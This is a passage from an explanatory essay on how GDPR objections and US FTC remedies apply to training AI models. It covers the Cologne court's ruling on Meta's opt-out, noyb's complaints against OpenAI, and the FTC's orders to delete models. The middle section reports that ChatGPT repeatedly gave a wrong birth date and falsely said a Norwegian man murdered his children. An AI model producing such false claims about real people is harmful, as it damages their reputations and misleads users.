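A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, went to court to stop Meta's training. It argued that Meta needed users' consent and that an opt-out was not enough. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne heard the case on 22 May 2025 and refused the injunction before training was due to start on 27 May.

The court made this decision in urgent proceedings, which involve only a summary examination of the law. It allowed training to begin with an opt-out in place, but did not have to decide what Meta owes someone who objects a year later, when the posts have already changed the model's weights. Developers can cite the ruling in support of legitimate interest, but it gives them little support for refusing a late objection.

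Other authorities still had doubts. Barczentewicz reports that those that informed the public about Meta's plan listed the effectiveness of the right to object among the open issues. Hamburg's authority questioned the use of old posts, whose writers could not have expected AI training at the time. After the ruling, it decided not to use the GDPR's urgency procedure against Meta. Barczentewicz finds Hamburg's doubts puzzling because the same authority had argued that language models store no personal data. The two positions are compatible, however, because a company processes personal data while training a model even if the finished model contains none.

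### Complaints about false statements

Some people object because a chatbot says something untrue about them. In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date but could block answers to questions containing the person's name, which would also suppress everything else about them.

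noyb filed a second, more serious complaint in Norway in March 2025. ChatGPT had told a man with no criminal record that he had murdered two of his children, mixing this with correct details about his family and home town. A later version searched the web and no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. It asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model.

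These complaints rest mainly on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, rather than on the right to object. They are still relevant because they show that removing documents about the person might not help. No document accused the Norwegian man of murder. The model generated the accusation, presumably from patterns in other texts, and without any documents about him it would have had even fewer correct facts to draw on. A filter, despite its faults, suits such a case better than retraining without his data.

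OpenAI currently leaves much of the work to the person affected. It asks them for reliable evidence that the information is wrong and says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. Someone falsely accused of a crime may struggle to document that nothing happened.

### When authorities order a model deleted

The strongest remedy does exist, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against unfair and deceptive business practices, has used it several times:

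| Year | Company | What went wrong | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | it took data from Facebook users by deception | the data and any algorithms derived from it |
| 2021 | Everalbum | it misled users of its photo app about face recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | the photos and the models trained on users' photos |
| 2022 | WW, formerly Weight Watchers | its app collected children's data without parental consent | the data and the algorithms built with it |
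| 2023 | Rite Aid | the pharmacy chain used face recognition without reasonable safeguards | customers' images and the algorithms built with them |

None of these cases concerned a general-purpose language model. The companies could do without the systems or build new ones, whereas an order against a model like the one in the example would destroy $50 million of training and a product that many people use.

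The FTC cases also involved a different kind of violation. The companies had obtained, kept or used data improperly, and this affected a whole group, so deleting the entire model was a fitting remedy and nobody had to work out which weights came from whose data. When one person objects to lawful training, the violation, if there is one, starts only when the developer refuses without sufficient reason, and it concerns one part in 100 million of the corpus. Deleting the model would take it away from everyone else.

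European law makes a similar distinction. Deleting the whole model is a possible remedy if the training was unlawful, but a later objection only stops the use of the objector's data from then on.

An intermediate case is the person who objects in time but whose data the developer uses anyway, perhaps because a setting did not work or a search missed some documents. Training on that person's data was probably unlawful, although training on everyone else's may have been lawful. The developer could still argue that retraining is disproportionate, but this argument would be weaker than against a late objection, because the developer caused the expense itself by ignoring a request that would have cost almost nothing to honour.

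Everalbum falls partly into this group, because some of its users had closed their accounts and expected the company to delete their photos. The FTC objected that Everalbum had promised to delete them and had not. Under US law, a company that breaks such a promise could face a deception case, which may help explain why LinkedIn and Anthropic state so plainly that an opt-out does not apply to models they have already trained.
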